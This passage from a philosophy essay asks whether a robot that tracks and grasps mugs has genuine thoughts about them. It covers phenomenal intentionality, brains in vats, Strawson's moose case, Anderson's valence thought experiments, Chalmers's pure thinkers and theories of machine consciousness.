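Part of the dispute is about words. Both sides can agree that label 17 varies with the left mug and guides the gripper, and they can suppose that the robot experiences nothing. If one side calls this intentionality and the other calls it mere aboutness, they haven't yet disagreed about the robot. The change in Strawson's position between the two papers is also partly verbal. In the later paper, he suggests it may be best to say that the states of unconscious things are never about anything, apart from whatever aboutness people give them.

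But the two sides also disagree about mistakes. After the covered swap, the robot treats the empty mug as the half-full one it lifted earlier. A tracking theorist can count this as an error, depending on how the robot's tracker learned. Strawson holds that things without experience "do not and cannot get things wrong". They disagree about whether the robot has failed to meet a standard that exists apart from anyone's purposes, and they would still disagree if they gave up the word "intentionality".

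### Experience with nothing there

Suppose one person looks at the left mug while another, in an empty room, hallucinates a mug exactly like it. Philosophers also imagine a brain in a vat, a physical duplicate of a normal person's brain, and a computer that gives it the same stimulation the normal brain receives. If the normal person believes they are lying on a beach, the brain in the vat seems to believe the same about itself, although it is wrong.

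Defenders of the phenomenal intentionality theory use the brain in a vat as evidence. They argue that it seems to have beliefs about beaches without any of the usual connections to beaches, so its experience must direct those beliefs. Wilson objects that this intuition comes from theory and that opponents needn't share it. A tracking theorist can also reply that a brain removed from a body last week has the right history for thoughts about beaches. A clear test requires a brain that has always been in a vat and got there by accident, and intuitions about such a strange case may deserve less trust.

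Even if the defenders are right, neither the hallucinator nor the brain has a mug to think about. Directedness and availability come apart:

| Subject | Has experience directed at a mug, on this theory | Is in causal contact with a mug |
|---|---|---|
| Person looking at the left mug | Yes | Yes |
| Person hallucinating a mug | Yes | No |
| Brain in a vat | Yes | No |
| Robot facing the mugs, if it is unconscious | No | Yes |

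Strawson accepts this result. In his example, Lucy and Louis have exactly the same experience, which is like thinking about a certain moose called Mandy. Lucy has it because she has seen Mandy or pictures of her. Louis has never had any contact with a moose, and a freak event in his brain causes his experience. Lucy is thinking about Mandy, but Louis is not thinking about any actual animal, although he believes he is. Since their experiences are the same, only the causes can explain the difference.

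So Strawson's account requires both experience and causes. A causal chain leads back from Lucy's thought through her nerves and the light to Mandy, and her experience determines which link in the chain she is thinking about. This holds even if she mistakes a rock in the mist for Mandy, because she still takes it to be a solid thing over there, which is enough for her thought to be about the rock.

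Experience alone can't determine which particular thing a thought is about, as the case of the two identical mugs illustrates. Pautz argues more generally that if what experience is like depends only on the subject's intrinsic properties, it can't fix thoughts about a particular thing, because two people with the same intrinsic properties can be thinking about different things.

Defenders of these theories have several ways to explain how a thought can be about a particular thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with Alice and Twin Alice, who have exactly the same experiences but live on different planets. Each has a brother called Bob, and each thinks "Bob is happy".

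Some defenders, including Brian Loar, Horgan and Tienson, give each thought two contents. The first comes from experience and is the same for both women, roughly that a person with certain Bob-like characteristics is happy. The second depends on both the first and the thinker's surroundings, and concerns one particular Bob. Siewert and Katalin Farkas recognise only the shared content but say that its truth depends on the context, much as "it is raining here" can be true in one town and false in another. A few philosophers combine the theory with naive realism, so that the object itself is part of the conscious experience.

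On the first two approaches, consciousness makes a thought directed, and the thinker's situation determines which object it is about. This changes how a sceptic about machines should argue. The sceptic originally argued that a thought can be directed at a particular thing only if that thing is available to the thinker, and that a machine lacks whatever availability requires. But if availability is largely a matter of causal contact, the robot may have what it requires. The sceptic can instead argue that all original directedness requires consciousness and that the robot isn't conscious. This argument doesn't depend on perception, so better cameras and tracking would not affect it unless they made the robot conscious.

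### Whether feelings matter more than awareness

The theories so far assume that the relevant kind of consciousness is awareness of what a thought is about. Anderson explores the possibility that intentionality instead requires valence, the positive or negative quality of feelings such as pleasure, satisfaction, pain and frustration.

The idea develops a remark by the philosopher William Robinson about an imaginary robot called Frp. Frp can find a pharmacy on a map, take the right buses, pay for a prescription and bring it home. Robinson thinks that Frp's words have genuine content because of what it can do. But Frp has no sensations or feelings, so its actions have no point *for it*, though its owner may care whether the prescription arrives. Anderson asks whether this lack could be a reason to doubt that Frp has beliefs at all, since truth and falsity don't matter to it either.

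Humans have both awareness and valence, and ordinary robots may have neither, so comparing humans with robots can't show which is important. Anderson therefore imagines two creatures, one with awareness but no valence and one with valence but no awareness.

Aval is consciously aware of what it perceives and believes, but nothing feels good or bad to it. It can move around and avoid danger, but only because unconscious mechanisms control its behaviour.

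Algedon has a digital camera and a computer in place of conscious perception and thought. The computer stores sentences about the world, and Algedon is never aware of what they mean, but they affect how it feels. Algedon feels happy if the computer stores a sentence meaning that Algedon's dog Scruffy enjoys being its pet, and unhappy if the computer stores a sentence meaning the opposite.

The boldest view would be that Algedon, which has valence, has real intentionality, while Aval, which has no valence, does not. Anderson doesn't settle on this view and would probably reject the claim that valence is necessary. It is hard to deny that Aval understands a thought if it is consciously aware of what the thought means. Anderson finds it more defensible to say that either kind of consciousness is enough for real intentionality.

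The case for Algedon relies partly on how we would treat it. Anderson suggests that if we lived among Algedons, we might sympathise with them and take their stored sentences to have real content. Our reaction might be good evidence that they deserve moral concern, but it is weaker evidence about what they think. Algedon's happiness also doesn't make the sentence refer to Scruffy, because the same sentence could produce exactly the same feeling if it tracked a neighbour's dog. So even if valence can turn stored information into genuine thought, something like tracking still has to determine what the thought is about.

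The proposal has the odd result that the robot with the mugs could have real thoughts about the left mug without any visual experience of it, if its records affected its feelings and it felt satisfaction on grasping the mug. A robot with rich visual experience but no feelings would be like Aval. On the view Anderson finds most defensible, both robots would qualify as having real thoughts.

### Thinking without senses

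If thought depends on consciousness and not on perception, it might be possible without any senses. Chalmers argues that it is, using the example of "pure thinkers", which can think but have never had senses or even mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a floating man who comes into existence fully formed in empty air, sees and touches nothing, and still knows that he exists. Unlike a pure thinker, the floating man has senses, though he isn't using them.

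Pure thinkers seem conceivable, but Chalmers looks for reasons they might still be impossible. One theory holds that all concepts are partly sensory, but the evidence supports this for concepts such as red and not for concepts such as two. Another theory ties all thought to the thinker's surroundings, but the usual arguments for it concern only thoughts about things like water. Chalmers concludes that pure thinkers are probably possible. They could judge that one plus one is two, think "I exist", and speculate about the laws of an outside world.

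However, a pure thinker could not think "that mug", because it would have no perceptual demonstratives. Chalmers thinks it would probably have no singular concepts of things outside itself. At best, it could use descriptions such as "the thing causing this thought".

Chalmers then adds the ability to understand and produce language. A thinker that receives enough sentences about Barack Obama could begin to think about him, because the name connects it to him through other speakers. If someone says "that person is hungry", it could pick up the reference and think about that person, but it would be relying on the speaker's perception rather than its own.

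Chalmers's argument counts against tying machine thought in general to perception, but it leaves some thoughts that only perception makes possible. If a chatbot can think, it could think about a particular mug that someone has described to it. But only a system that receives information from the mug itself could think "that mug" without relying on someone else who sees it.

It isn't clear that the phenomenal intentionality theory allows pure thinkers. Chalmers imagines them as conscious, with experiences of thinking and reasoning but no sensations. This fits the view that thinking has its own feel. But Pautz believes that all definite content comes from sensory experience, so on his view a pure thinker would apparently have no definite thoughts, even about numbers.

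A model that takes in images and one that takes in only text both receive strings of numbers and may process them in similar ways. Engineers could also convert an image file into text for the second model. It would be surprising if such a small difference gave only the first model sensory experiences. Chalmers considers three answers: neither model could have sensory experiences, both could, or only the first could because images play a different enough role in it. He tentatively leans towards saying that a text-only model could also have them when it processes images converted into text, but he leaves open whether such systems are conscious.

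### Whether the robot could be conscious

On the phenomenal intentionality theory, whether the robot's perception could make objects available for it to think about depends on whether a machine could be conscious. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, propose checking AI systems for features that are important in scientific theories of consciousness. Many of these theories are functional, so they could apply to machines. Finding such a feature in a machine is some evidence that the machine is conscious, which is stronger if the theory is more credible.

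The theories differ on which features matter. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it wins a competition for a limited "workspace" that makes it available to many specialised systems at once. Recurrent processing theory emphasises signals that return from later stages of perception to earlier ones. Higher-order theories require a system to monitor its own perceptual states, for instance by separating reliable ones from noise. Some lists of these features also include learning to pursue goals and modelling how one's movements affect what one senses.

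The example robot would meet only some of the criteria drawn from functional theories. Its planner, arm and language module can all use what it stores under label 17, which resembles a workspace. But if they can use every label at any time, nothing has to compete for entry. If the robot has learned how a mug's appearance changes as it moves its cameras, it has one of the features connected with bodies and action. Engineers could add feedback between stages, a bottleneck and a monitor. Functional theories therefore predict that a robot with sensors could be conscious if it had the right organisation, but that having cameras is not enough.

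The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), doubts that the right computation is sufficient for consciousness. Seth argues that brains don't have a clear division between software and hardware, so we can't assume that another material could do everything that matters. Seth also argues that the brain's most basic task is to keep the body within the limits it needs to survive, and that experience grows out of the predictions the brain makes to do this. Just as a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, a simulation of a brain may not produce experience.

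On this view, the example robot is not conscious, and adding a workspace or better cameras wouldn't change that. Having an arm doesn't make it conscious either, because its body isn't alive and its processing does nothing to maintain its parts. A machine that had to maintain its own materials, as cells do, would be a better candidate for consciousness. Functionalists can give the same reply here as to Noë, that the right organisation would be enough.

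There is no agreed test for deciding between these views, and even proof that the robot was conscious would not show that it had thoughts about the mugs. The earlier of Strawson's papers describes a creature that looks after horses competently but whose only experiences are flashes of colour, which arise inside it and have no effect on what it does. Strawson denies that being conscious and dealing successfully with horses is enough to give the creature thoughts about them. Likewise, a robot with similar flashes would not have thoughts about the mugs unless its experience played some part in how it perceived and dealt with them.
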